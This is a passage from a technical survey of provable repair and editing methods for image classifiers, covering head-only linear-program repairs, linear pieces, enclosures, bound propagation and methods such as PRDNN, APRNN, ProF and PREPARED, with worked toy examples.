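Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to the drawdown set in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*. They argue that the ImageNet validation set "does not adequately examine locality", which is whether an edit leaves unrelated predictions unchanged, because most of its images are easy and lie far from any decision boundary. They collected 2,071 images on which the original ViT-B/16 was close to undecided, from the validation set and from two collections of drawings and other renditions. In terms of the toy head, they test on images like (1, 0.9) instead of (3, 0.5). None of these papers reports PRoViT's results on such a set, so its near-zero drawdown shows that it preserves accuracy on typical clean photographs, but not whether it does so on borderline images.

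### Why transformers might differ from convolutional networks

Nawas and colleagues suggest that the architectures distill information from images differently, and leave the theory to future work. The explanations below are hypotheses, and their experiments do not distinguish between them.

Before repair, ResNet152 classified 10–12% of the repair images correctly and VGG19 7–9%, compared with 16–24% for the transformers. The convolutional networks' heads therefore had more errors to correct and may have needed larger changes. But VGG19, which had the lowest starting accuracy, lost far less accuracy on other images than ResNet152 did under the LP.

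The signs of the features may also matter. In ResNet152 and VGG19, the features come out of ReLUs, so they are never negative. The smallest L-infinity repair of a single image raises the weight of every active feature by the same amount, which, with non-negative features, can only raise the class's logit on other images. Vision transformer features pass through a normalization layer and take both signs, so on an unrelated image the increases and decreases partly cancel. This might explain why ResNet152 did worse than the transformers, although VGG19 also has non-negative features.

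Training is another possible cause, since vision transformers usually get stronger data augmentation than older convolutional networks did. Ropinski and Kranz provide some evidence that training matters even when the architecture stays the same. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, in several ways and asked the agent Claude Opus 5.5 to move one species to the other class. The median size of the agent's change to the head was 7.5 on normally trained networks and 1.4 on networks whose training had included such edits.

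They also compared ResNet-18 with ViT-B/16 under the same standard training. Their score is the share of target images that the edit gets right minus the share of other images that it disturbs. The transformer scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about 0.1 or less. Nawas and colleagues also found that transformers did better than ResNet152, but by a much larger margin.

Neural collapse is a more theoretical candidate explanation. Researchers have found that, late in training, the feature vectors of each class's training images gather around their mean, the class means spread out at equal and maximal angles, and the head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean. If transformers collapsed more strongly than convolutional networks, their clean images would lie far from the decision boundaries. A small change to the head could then change the labels of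 corrupted images that had strayed from the clusters, while changing the labels of few clean ones.

The available theory gives no reason to expect such a difference. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions of regularized training approach collapse in both architectures as the number of layers grows. The proof covers residual networks with the same kind of normalization layer that transformers use, so it does not cover ResNet152, which uses a different kind, or VGG19, which has no residual connections. In experiments on handwritten digits, small images and film reviews, using networks of width 64 with 2 to 34 blocks, collapse increased with depth in both architectures.

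The number of feature dimensions even favors ResNet152. Spreading 1,000 class means at equal and maximal angles takes at least 999 dimensions. ResNet152 has 2,048, while the largest standard version of DeiT has 768 and cannot reach the exact pattern. Yet the LP repaired DeiT with almost no loss. Approximate collapse could still differ between the networks in practice. An easy test would be to measure how tightly the classes cluster in the four repaired networks, using validation images as well as training images because drawdown depends on the validation images.

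### The case for editing inner layers

Researchers who edit vision transformers without guarantees have mostly focused on the backbone. Yang and colleagues leave the head frozen because it holds only a small fraction of the weights. They fine-tuned groups of three consecutive layers in ViT-B/16 on 100 volleyball photographs that the network had misclassified as basketballs. Fine-tuning the feedforward networks in layers 8 to 10 of 12 gave the best balance between correcting similar images and leaving others alone. Fine-tuning the attention modules changed too many other predictions.

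Their method then uses a second network, which they train on photographs with patches pasted in from other images, to select which weights in those three feedforward networks to change for each misclassified image. Gradient descent adjusts only those weights, which make up between 0.83% and 12.4% of the model, depending on the setting. On a benchmark of 2,354 natural photographs, 860 generated oil paintings and 1,092 generated images with stage lighting, the method achieved a better trade-off than nine others. Each edit corrects one image, and most of the methods succeeded on nearly every image they edited.

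Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, reach a different conclusion about where to edit, finding that attention modules influence a vision transformer's predictions more than feedforward networks do. Their method identifies the attention heads (parallel units inside an attention module, unrelated to the classification head) most responsible for an error and removes their features. It then learns a projection matrix that refines the image representation, to protect predictions on unrelated images. If the projection acts on the final feature vector, multiplying the classification head's weights by the same matrix would produce the same logits, so this step would be equivalent to a last-layer edit.

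*RepTran* changes a different part of the model, the feedforward network of the last encoder block. The method scores weights by how strongly they contribute to a type of error, such as one class that the network often mistakes for another, and selects 472 of them. An evolutionary search then looks for new values that fix the errors and keep correct predictions. Over 18 types of error in a vision transformer on two datasets of small images, the repaired networks corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on test images and broke 1.5% of the correct predictions. The repair rate ranged from 14.4% to 95.2%, and the worst break rate was 5.7%.

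*RepTran* also reports a comparison with PRoViT. PRoViT's variants had similar repair rates, and the LP variant broke 22% more predictions in relative terms. The comparison doesn't show how last-layer repair performs, because it applied PRoViT to the feedforward network of the last block instead of the classification head. In a vision transformer, there is a normalization layer between the two, so the logits are not linear in the edited weights and the exact LP for the head doesn't apply.

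For convolutional networks, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that the outcome of an edit depends heavily on which layer is edited, and that no fixed choice of layer is guaranteed to be the best. Earlier methods usually edited the final convolutional layer. The paper's finding counts against always editing the same layer, whether that is the head or an inner layer.

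None of these methods guarantees its result for a list of images or for a region, and they may stop before the model gets every listed image right. Yang and colleagues, for example, stop after 100 steps of gradient descent even if the model still gets the image wrong. Their comparison also doesn't include a method that edits only the head, so it cannot show that editing inner layers works better.

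Ropinski and Kranz let their agents change any weight in the network, but GPT-6 Astra edited the head in 291 of 292 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 296 of 308. The setup may have encouraged this, since the agents had no gradients and could read only 512 values at a time, which makes a single linear layer the easiest part to understand. Head edits had side effects here too, with the first edit usually lowering accuracy on the full test set by 5 to 10 points. After the agents had tried to undo the damage, the networks were still 3 to 4 points less accurate than at the start. The agents worked from five to eight images to correct and 64 whose predictions were to stay the same. Their classifiers had between 2 and 30 classes, so one changed class affected a much larger share of the test images than it would in ImageNet.

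## How a region of images maps into feature space

When the backbone is frozen, the head must give the correct output for every feature vector the backbone produces from a region of images, such as the line of images from a clear street sign to its foggy copy. The shape of this set of feature vectors depends on the backbone's layers.

### The shape of the feature image

The simplest case is a backbone that is locally linear over the region. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners x_1, …, x_k, with non-negative weights λ_1, …, λ_k that sum to 1. An affine function preserves such averages:

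g(λ_1·x_1 + … + λ_k·x_k) = λ_1·g(x_1) + … + λ_k·g(x_k)

The feature image is therefore the polytope spanned by the feature vectors of the corners, however many layers the backbone has.

Convolutional networks such as VGG19 and ResNet152 are piecewise linear, though usually not affine over a whole region. Convolutions are affine, and so is batch normalization in a finished network, which uses fixed means and standard deviations. A ReLU switches from one affine function to another when its input changes sign, and a max-pooling unit switches when a different input becomes the largest. These switches cut the region into smaller polytopes, called linear pieces, and the feature extractor g is affine on each. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states that a ReLU layer maps a union of polytopes to another union of polytopes, so, layer by layer, g maps the region to a union of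 polytopes. This union is usually not convex, so the average of two feature vectors from different pieces may not be the feature vector of any image in the region.

A vision transformer has no such pieces. Its attention modules use softmax, its feedforward networks usually use GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), and its normalization layers divide by a standard deviation. These functions are all real analytic, meaning each equals a convergent power series near every point. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves this for softmax attention and layer normalization. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) extends it to exact GELU and to whole transformers, provided each normalization layer adds a fixed positive constant to the variance before dividing. Both papers study language models, but vision transformers use the same layers after an affine step that turns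 patches into vectors.

If an analytic function is affine on any segment of a line, it is affine on the whole infinite line. A vision transformer's backbone ends in a normalization layer that keeps every feature within fixed bounds, and an affine function that stays bounded along an infinite line must be constant. So a vision transformer can be exactly linear over part of the fog line only if the fog doesn't change its features at all. Otherwise the line maps to a curve, and larger regions map to curved sets that polytopes can't describe exactly. A repair method must then work with an enclosure, a set that contains all the features of the region.

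### A bent path in a small network

Tao and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, three hidden ReLU units and one output. With the hidden layer as the backbone and the last layer as the head, the network is:

- f1 = ReLU(−x)
- f2 = ReLU(x − 2)
- f3 = ReLU(0.5·x)
- output = 0.5·f1 − 0.5·f2 + f3 − 0.5

The specification requires the output to lie between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. On this region f1 is 0, so the feature image is a path in the plane of f2 and f3. The path runs up from (0, 0.75) to (0, 1), bends at x = 2, where f2 starts to increase from 0, and continues to (1, 1.5).

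| x | (f2, f3) | Original output | After repairing the endpoints | After repairing the endpoints and the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (0, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Suppose the repair constrains only the two endpoints and may change only the head. The output at x = 3 has to fall by 0.1. Lowering the weight of f3 by δ lowers this output by 1.5δ, while lowering the weight of f2 or the bias by δ lowers it by only δ. The smallest L1 repair therefore lowers the weight of f3 from 1 to 0.933. Both endpoints now meet the specification, but the output at x = 2 is 0.433, and every input strictly between about 1.93 and 3 still violates the specification. These inputs make up more than two thirds of the region.

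Adding a constraint at the bend, x = 2, fixes this. The output there has to fall by 0.1, and only the weight of f3 and the bias can lower it, because f2 is 0. Reducing the weight to 0.9 gives the outputs in the last column, and the straight segments between those three points stay within the limits. Lowering the bias from −0.5 to −0.6 also works and has the same L1 size, so the smallest repair isn't unique.

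The failure doesn't depend on which layer changes. When Tao and colleagues edited the first layer's weights and the biases to repair only the corners of their regions, the output at x = 2 was 0.532.

### Which corners have to be checked

More generally, suppose the specification is a list of linear inequalities on the logits, such as the "street sign" logit exceeding every other logit by at least m, and the region splits into polytopes on each of which the backbone is affine. Then a head meets the specification on the whole region exactly when it meets it at the corners of every polytope. If the backbone is affine over the whole region, there is only one polytope, and checking the region's corners is enough.

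To prove this, take any image x in a piece with corners x_1, …, x_k. Its feature vector is a weighted average of the corners' feature vectors. The head is affine, so the logits z(x) are the same weighted average of z(x_1), …, z(x_k). If an inequality a · z ≤ c holds at every corner, then

a · z(x) = λ_1·(a · z(x_1)) + … + λ_k·(a · z(x_k)) ≤ λ_1·c + … + λ_k·c = c

and the inequality holds at x. Conversely, the corners are themselves images in the region, so a head that fails at one of them fails the specification.

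The proof works for every head, because the bends come from the backbone and changing the head doesn't affect them. A program can therefore list the corners once, before the repair, and add their feature vectors to the LP as ordinary repair images. The LP is then sound and complete for head repairs over the region, just as it is for single images. Some of its inequalities may be redundant, because a corner adds no new constraint if its feature vector is a weighted average of the others.

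Testing whether a region is a single piece takes one run of the network per corner. The backbone is affine over the region if every ReLU is in the same on-or-off state at all the corners and every max-pooling unit picks the same input at all of them. This is because, while the earlier units keep their states, the input to each later unit is an affine function of the image, so an input that is positive at all the corners is positive everywhere between them. In the small network, the input to the ReLU of f2 is −0.5 at x = 1.5 and 1 at x = 3, so the region fails the test.

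The rule needs a specification made of linear inequalities that must all hold. A specification that allows either "street sign" or "traffic light" does not have this form. Suppose the logits for street sign, traffic light and parking meter are (2, −2, 0.5) at one end of a straight segment and (−2, 2, 0.5) at the other. Both ends satisfy the specification, but the midpoint has logits (0, 0, 0.5) and gets the label "parking meter".

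Sotoudeh and Thakur faced this problem with an aircraft collision-avoidance network that had to choose one of two permitted advisories. They replaced the "or" with a stricter requirement that the repaired network choose, at each corner, whichever of the two the original network preferred there. They state that any network meeting this requirement also has the original property. By the argument above, that follows only if all the corners of a piece get the same advisory. If two corners get different advisories, the network could still choose a third advisory at points between them.

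### Listing the linear pieces

PRDNN, the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, applies the rule directly. It lists the linear pieces of the network over each region, collects their corners, and runs its point repair on those corners. If the resulting linear program has no solution, no change to the chosen layer meets the specification.

Finding the pieces takes little computation when the region is a line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, gives an algorithm that follows the line through the network one layer at a time. Along a straight segment, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so one division shows where it crosses zero. In the small network, the input to the ReLU of f2 rises from −0.5 to 1 as x goes from 1.5 to 3, and it reaches zero a third of the way along, at x = 2. The algorithm splits the segment there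 and passes both parts to the next layer.

Most ReLUs don't switch along a given line, and the paper reports that the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. It can therefore handle fairly large networks, but only when the region is a line. In PRDNN's experiment with handwritten digits, 100 fog lines produced 16,024 corners, or about 80 pieces per line, since each piece has two corners.

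In two dimensions the pieces are polygons. PRDNN finds them with *SyReNN* (2021), which takes one- or two-dimensional polytopes given by their corners and returns the network's pieces. SyReNN uses floating-point arithmetic, so the bends it finds are subject to rounding error.

PRDNN stops at two dimensions because the number of pieces grows very quickly with the dimension of the region. Each ReLU in the first layer makes one flat cut through the region. With 100 units, the largest possible number of pieces after this single layer is:

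| Dimensions of the region | Most pieces from 100 cuts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 |
| 100 or more | 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Later layers cut these pieces further. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results that a whole network with m units divides an n-dimensional region into around m^n pieces in expectation, and the worst case is exponential. Their aircraft network has only five inputs and 13,350 parameters, but they could not list its pieces over a five-dimensional region, so they repaired two-dimensional slices instead.

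Verification researchers face the same growth when they compute exact feature images. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes a method that splits the set of possible values wherever a ReLU may switch, and proves that one ReLU layer can produce up to 2^N sets, where N is the number of pixels in the layer's input. Its tests included VGG16 and VGG19, and according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the size of the input region affected performance more than the size of the network. However, *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) states that exact methods scale poorly to deep networks. Both judgments fit the counts above, because a large network can have few pieces over a small enough region, while even a single layer can have too many over a wide region.

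### Why head-only repair leaves an ordinary network

In PRDNN's two-copy network, each unit of the second copy takes its on-or-off state from the first copy instead of from its own input. The repair changes one layer of the second copy.

If the repaired layer is an inner one, the result may no longer be an ordinary network. In the small example, suppose the repair changes the weight on x in f2 from 1 to 1.1 in the second copy. The unit still switches on at x = 2, because the first copy determines when it does. But at that point the value of f2 in the second copy jumps from 0 to 1.1·2 − 2 = 0.2, so the output drops by 0.1. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot have such a jump. This is why Sotoudeh and Thakur include the corner at a bend twice, once for each of the pieces that meet there.

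When only the head changes, the second copy's earlier weights match those of the first copy, so the states it receives are the ones it would have computed itself. Its output is W·g(x) + b with the new W and b, so the repaired network is the original with a new head.

The duplicate corners also become unnecessary. Both entries for x = 2 have the same feature vector, so they give the same inequalities. A fog line with 80 pieces has 81 distinct corners, but PRDNN lists 160, so a program that repairs only the head can drop almost half of its inequalities.

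### Moving the bends out of the region

APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, changes the earlier layers until the region contains no bends, so there is no need to list the pieces. It picks a reference point in the region and records which units are on at that point. An LP then looks for a small change to the weights and biases that puts every unit in the same state at every corner of the region as at the reference point. By the test described above, the network is then affine over the whole region.

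For the small network, with x = 1.5 as the reference point, f2 must be off at both ends of the region. The LP changes f2's weight from 1 to 0.75 and its bias from −2 to −2.25, which moves the bend from x = 2 to x = 3, the edge of the region. It also lowers f3's weight on x from 0.5 to 0.333. The feature vectors (f2, f3) at the two ends are now (0, 0.5) and (0, 1), with a straight segment between them. A second LP changes the head so that both ends meet the specification, with outputs of 0.1 and 0.4.

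In deeper networks, APRNN shifts the layers in groups, from first to last. Each LP solves for the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and the later ones in its group. Solving for the weights of two layers at once would make the problem quadratic, because the unknown weights would be multiplied together. The method runs in time polynomial in the network size and the total number of corners, and it doesn't limit the dimension of the region. Its region experiments used small networks for handwritten digits and collision avoidance, while its repairs of VGG19 and ResNet152 covered only individual images.

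However, the shift means the backbone is no longer frozen, and it also changes the features of images outside the region. At x = 4, outside the region, (f2, f3) changes from (2, 2) to (0.75, 1.333). Any other head on the same backbone would need retesting. With a frozen backbone, APRNN can repair the head over a region only if the backbone is already locally linear there.

The shift wasn't necessary in this example. The full specification of Tao and colleagues also requires outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 for inputs from −1.5 to −0.5, and their repaired head has weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.6 and bias −0.2. With the original, unshifted first layer, this head outputs 0.25, 0.4 and 0.2 at x = 1.5, 2 and 3. On the other region its output goes linearly from 0.1 to −0.1, so it meets the whole specification. The shift does avoid having to find the bend, which is trivial here but can be impossible for a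 region with many dimensions.

Such a shift cannot help with a vision transformer, because the argument that the transformer has no linear pieces holds for any weights. Changing the weights can make the backbone affine over a region only by making its features constant there.

### Regions with too many corners

PRDNN and APRNN both start from a list of the region's corners, which is short for some useful regions. Tao and colleagues rotated a foggy handwritten 8 by seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees and required the label "8" on the polytope with these seven images as corners. Each image has 784 pixels, but seven points span at most six dimensions. The points between the corners are blends of the rotated images, with several faint copies of the digit on top of one another. The guarantee covers these blends but not images rotated by intermediate angles. After the repair, the network labeled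 99.3% of the same digits correctly when the researchers rotated them in steps of one degree.

A box around an image has too many corners to list. Each corner sets every pixel independently to one of its two extremes, so the box around a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. None of them is redundant in pixel space, because no corner of a box is an average of the others. Limiting the pixels to valid brightness values doesn't reduce the number, since a black pixel that can only get brighter still has two extremes.

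Each extra pixel that varies doubles the number of corners. The largest box that Tao and colleagues repaired let 16 pixels vary, which gives 65,536 corners. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 pixel values, so a box around it has 2^150,528 corners. Even if the backbone were affine over the whole box, no program could run it on all of them. But 301,056 inequalities, two for each pixel value, describe the same box, so a method that works from the inequalities doesn't have to list the corners.

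## Repairing the head over a whole region

Listing linear pieces works only for regions with few of them, and a vision transformer has none. A repair can instead use an enclosure Z of the feature image and require the head to be right on all of Z:

(w_l − w_i) · v + b_l − b_i ≥ m, for every v in Z and every class i other than l

The repair is sound because, for any image x in the region, g(x) lies in Z, so the inequality holds at v = g(x) and the repaired network labels x correctly. The proof requires only that Z contain the features of every image in the region, so it holds for a backbone of any size or architecture.

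Repairing the head over Z isn't complete, because the head must also be correct on vectors in Z that no image in the region produces. Even if no head is correct on all of Z, one may still be correct on every feature vector that images in the region produce.

Exact repair over a region is probably much harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most k parameters can make a network correct on every input in a region. If the new values come from a finite grid, this problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, a class of questions of the form "is there a change such that for every input…" that is believed to contain problems harder than any in NP. The paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ.

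### The worst point of a box

The simplest enclosure is a box with centre c and radii r, in which feature j ranges from c_j − r_j to c_j + r_j. Let a = w_l − w_i be the weight difference between the correct class and a rival. The term a_j·v_j is smallest at the lower end of the range if a_j is positive and at the upper end if a_j is negative. In both cases the smallest value is a_j·c_j − r_j·|a_j|. Every feature in a box can take its worst value at the same time, so the worst margin over the box is

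a · c − r · |a| + b_l − b_i

where |a| is the list of absolute values. For ViT-B/16, this formula replaces a check of 2^768 corners.

The absolute values don't prevent the use of a linear program. For each feature, the program adds a variable s_j with s_j ≥ a_j and s_j ≥ −a_j, and requires

a · c − r · s + b_l − b_i ≥ m

Since s_j is at least |a_j| and the radii aren't negative, the left side never exceeds the worst margin over the box, and the two are equal when s_j = |a_j|. The program therefore finds a head for the box whenever one exists. The variables s depend on the two classes but not on the region, so a second region with the same label adds only n − 1 inequalities for n classes, as many as a single image does.

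In the toy head with two features, the smallest L-infinity repair gave class 2 the weights (0.3, 1.3) and the bias 0.3, which put an image with features (2, 1) in class 2 with a margin of 0.2. Now suppose the region's features fill a box around (2, 1) with radius 0.1. Against class 1, the weight difference is (−0.7, 1.3), and the worst margin is

(−0.7·2 + 1.3·1) − 0.1·(0.7 + 1.3) + 0.3 = 0

The worst point is (2.1, 0.9), where both classes have a logit of 2.1. Adding 0.35 instead of 0.3 to each weight and the bias gives weights of (0.35, 1.35) and a bias of 0.35. This raises the worst margin to 0.05 − 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.2, as required.

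A positive margin m matters more here than for single images, because nobody can run the repaired network on every image in a region to check for rounding errors. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies edits over continuous input regions, notes that a certificate with zero margin may not hold for the program the computer runs, but one with enough slack does.

PRoViT edits only the classes in K, the labels in the specification, and this restriction also works for boxes. A class i outside K keeps its weights and bias, so its highest logit over the box, w_i · c + r · |w_i| + b_i, is a constant. The new logit of l must exceed the largest of these constants everywhere in the box. If a head solves the full program, adding the same large enough number to every bias in K makes it satisfy this condition too, so the restriction again never makes a solvable repair problem unsolvable.

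### Enclosures described by inequalities

Unlike a box, a polytope can include relations between features. A program can use the polytope's inequalities directly, without listing its corners. Suppose Z is the set of all v with D·v ≤ e, where the matrix D has one row per inequality. The task is to find the smallest value of a · v over Z.

Take any list of non-negative multipliers λ, one per inequality, with Dᵀλ = −a. Then for every v in Z

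a · v = −λ · (D·v) ≥ −λ · e

so each such λ gives a lower bound. The duality theorem of linear programming states that the best λ gives the exact minimum if Z is bounded and not empty. The repair program can therefore treat λ as extra unknowns and require

λ ≥ 0, Dᵀλ = −(w_l − w_i), −e · λ + b_l − b_i ≥ m

The enclosure fixes D and e before the repair, so these conditions are jointly linear in the weights, biases and multipliers. The program needs a separate λ for each pair of region and rival class.

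Suppose that in the toy example the first feature never exceeds the second by more than 1.1. This cuts off the corner (2.1, 0.9), where the difference is 1.2. For the original repair, multiplying v1 − v2 ≤ 1.1 by 0.7 and v2 ≥ 0.9 by 0.6 and combining them gives

−0.7·v1 + 1.3·v2 ≥ −0.77 + 0.54 = −0.23

With the bias of 0.3, the worst margin is 0.07 instead of 0. Each weight and the bias must now increase by 0.333 to restore a margin of 0.2, compared with 0.35 for the full box.

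This technique comes from robust optimization, which seeks decisions that stay valid for every possible value of uncertain data. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) states that when a linear program's uncertain coefficients range over a polytope, its robust version is also equivalent to a linear program. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) derives this result through duality, and *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also shows that a box is a special case.

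*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applies both forms to the last layer of networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people. Each region contains all versions of one person that differ in sensitive attributes such as gender, and may include small changes in other attributes. The network must give the whole region the same decision, but either decision is allowed. Allowing either decision requires a binary variable for each region, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. A region with a fixed label doesn't need this variable.

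The ProF method guarantees its result over regions, but it doesn't keep the original backbone. It first adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent to shrink the boxes around the features, and freezes them only for the last step.

### What a loose enclosure costs

The small network from Tao and colleagues, whose features follow a bent path, shows how much a loose enclosure can worsen a repair. Its output, −0.5·f2 + f3 − 0.5, must stay between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3. Repairing the head over the exact path takes an L1 change of 0.1.

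The box around the path lets f2 range from 0 to 1 and f3 from 0.75 to 1.5. Over this box the output varies by 0.5·1 + 1·0.75 = 1.25, but the specification allows a variation of at most 0.4. Changing a weight by δ reduces the variation by at most δ, so the head has to change by at least 0.85. The smallest change that works is 1.067, which sets the weight of f2 to 0, the weight of f3 to 0.533 and the bias to −0.4. This is more than ten times the change needed for the real path, because the box contains points such as (f2, f3) = (0, 1.5), where the original output is 1, while the output on the path never exceeds 0.5.

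Splitting the region and drawing a box around each part helps, but slowly at first:

| Enclosure | Smallest L1 change to the head |
|---|---|
| One box | 1.067 |
| Two boxes, split at the bend (x = 2) | 0.933 |
| Five boxes, with the part after the bend cut into four | 0.200 |
| 21 boxes, with the part after the bend cut into twenty | 0.122 |
| Exact path | 0.100 |

Two boxes are still poor even though each covers a single linear piece, because a box fits a diagonal line badly.

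A polytope needs a smaller change. The triangle with corners (0, 0.75), (0, 1) and (1, 1.5) contains the path and has all its corners on it, so repairing the triangle takes a change of only 0.1.

### Computing an enclosure through a deep backbone

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of the ways to enclose the features of a large backbone. It pushes a box through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer with weights A and bias d maps a box with centre c and radii r to one with centre A·c + d and radii |A|·r. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each range. If the box at one layer contains every possible value, so does the box at the next, so by induction the final box contains every possible feature vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same proof for tighter relaxations and notes that these may add values that no input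 produces but must include every value that some input does produce.

Interval bounds are loose because they treat the units of a layer as independent. An example from Ma and colleagues has inputs x1 between 0 and 8 and x2 between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + 6·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − 6·x2)

The features h1 and h2 can each reach 14, so the box contains the point (14, 14). No input produces that point, because h1 reaches 14 only when x2 = 1 and h2 only when x2 = −1. The output, 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2, must not be negative. Its minimum is −1.8 over the box but −0.6 over the features that inputs can produce. The smallest L1 repair is 0.129 for the box and 0.075 for the exact features.

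This error can compound with depth. Suppose each layer is linear and maps (u, v) to ((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2). Applying this map twice returns the original point, so after any even number of layers the true set is the original box. The interval method multiplies the radii by √2 at every layer, so after 20 layers its box is 1,024 times as wide as the true one. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) defines a network's tightness as the width of the best possible box divided by the width of the propagated one, which here is 1/1,024. *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) found that the advantage of its tighter bounds over interval bounds grew with network depth.

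Linear bound propagation keeps some of the relations between units by bounding each unit above and below with linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. A ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 gets the upper line u·(z − l)/(u − l) and a lower line α·z, with α between 0 and 1. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains how tools compose these lines layer by layer and evaluate the result on the input box to get numerical bounds. One such method, α-CROWN, also tunes the slopes α.

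The choice of slope can greatly affect the size of the repair. In the bent-path example, the lower line for f2 can be 0 or x − 2. With 0, the smallest repair is 0.667, and with x − 2 it is 0.1, the same as for the exact path.

Linear bounds take more computation. The lines for a ReLU depend on bounds for its input, which the method computes by working back through all the earlier layers. The running time therefore grows with the square of the depth, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes.

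A repair can use the linear bounds as the enclosure, as ProF does. In the example with two hidden units, this requires a change of 0.098, compared with 0.129 for the box and 0.075 for the exact set. Ma and colleagues prove that their linear enclosure never requires a larger change than the box. The proof assumes that the linear enclosure lies inside the box, which isn't always true. In the bent-path example, the enclosure with the lower line x − 2 includes negative values of f2, which the box excludes. Adding the box's inequalities to the enclosure ensures that it lies inside the box, so the result holds.

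The linear enclosure keeps the input as part of the program, so the program's size depends on the dimension of the region. With m inputs and p features, ProF uses 2m + 2p multipliers for each lower or upper bound. A box around a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph, with 768 features, requires 302,592 multipliers and an enclosure with about 231 million coefficients. The fog line has a single input, the amount of fog, so it requires only 1,538 multipliers per rival class.

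### Splitting the region

Smaller regions have tighter enclosures, so a program can split the region, enclose the features of each part, and require the head to be right on all the enclosures. This is sound because the parts together cover the region. Verifiers also split regions this way. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a search that splits the inputs or fixes the on-or-off state of some ReLUs and keeps a sound relaxation for each part. A verifier can discard a part once it has proved the property there, but a repair has to put all the parts into one linear program because the same head must work on all of them.

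Cutting the fog line into 100 segments means computing 100 enclosures, but only once, because the backbone is frozen. As the segments get shorter, interval bounds for a continuous backbone shrink to the curve its features trace along the line. If some head classifies the whole line correctly with a positive margin, a fine enough split will therefore let the LP find a repair, even for a vision transformer.

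Splitting is far less useful for boxes of images. Halving the range of every pixel in a 28 × 28 image gives 2^784 parts, as many as the box has corners, so a method for such regions has to use a few large enclosures.

### How PREPARED works

PREPARED, by Tao and Thakur, edits only the last layers of a network, and the user chooses how many. The method has four steps.

1. A bound propagation tool encloses the values that enter the first editable layer in a constant box. Tao and Thakur use DeepPoly or auto_LiRPA for most networks and DeepT for transformers.

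2. PREPARED bounds the output of the first editable layer as a function of its new weights. If an input lies between p and q and its weight w is unknown, the product is at most the larger of w·p and w·q. The LP adds a variable V with V ≥ w·p and V ≥ w·q, and a second variable for the lower bound in the same way. Summing these and adding the bias gives exact bounds on each unit for any choice of weights. Ordinary verifiers can't do this because they treat the weights as constants.

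3. PREPARED carries these bounds through the remaining layers. The upper bound of a ReLU is exact, since it only has to be at least 0 and at least the upper bound of the ReLU's input. The lower bound would need an "or", so PREPARED replaces it with c times the lower bound of the input, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. In the next linear layer, the input bounds are already unknowns, so PREPARED, like APRNN, avoids quadratic terms by keeping the weights of these later layers and changing only their biases.

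4. Finally, it requires that the bounds on the logits satisfy the specification, so the lower bound of the correct logit has to be above the upper bound of every other logit. An LP solver then finds the smallest change to the weights and biases.

Steps 2 and 3 are called parametric linear relaxation because the bounds are linear constraints whose parameters are the new weights. Apart from computing the first box, the program grows only polynomially with the size of the editable layers. To repair several regions, PREPARED adds a copy of the constraints for each one. If a region may have one of several labels, PREPARED uses a mixed-integer program.

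When PREPARED edits only the head, it skips step 3, and its bounds on each logit are exact for the box. But comparing separate bounds is stricter than bounding the difference between two logits. In the toy example, the class 2 logit is lowest at (1.9, 0.9) and the class 1 logit is highest where the first feature is 2.1, so no point in the box has both. Separate bounds require increasing each number by 0.368, compared with 0.35 for the worst-margin formula.

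The variables V also depend on the region. Tao and Thakur count about 3.07 million constraints per region for a head with 768 features and 1,000 classes. The formula with centres and radii avoids most of these constraints.

### PREPARED on image classifiers

Tao and Thakur repaired two convolutional image classifiers, one for CIFAR10 and one for TinyImageNet. For each classifier, they took 50 foggy images that it misclassified and required a guarantee of the correct label throughout a box around each image. The box's radius per pixel value was 0.5/255 for CIFAR10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. They allowed edits to as many as the last five layers, but the final result for both networks came from editing only the last layer, with the backbone frozen.

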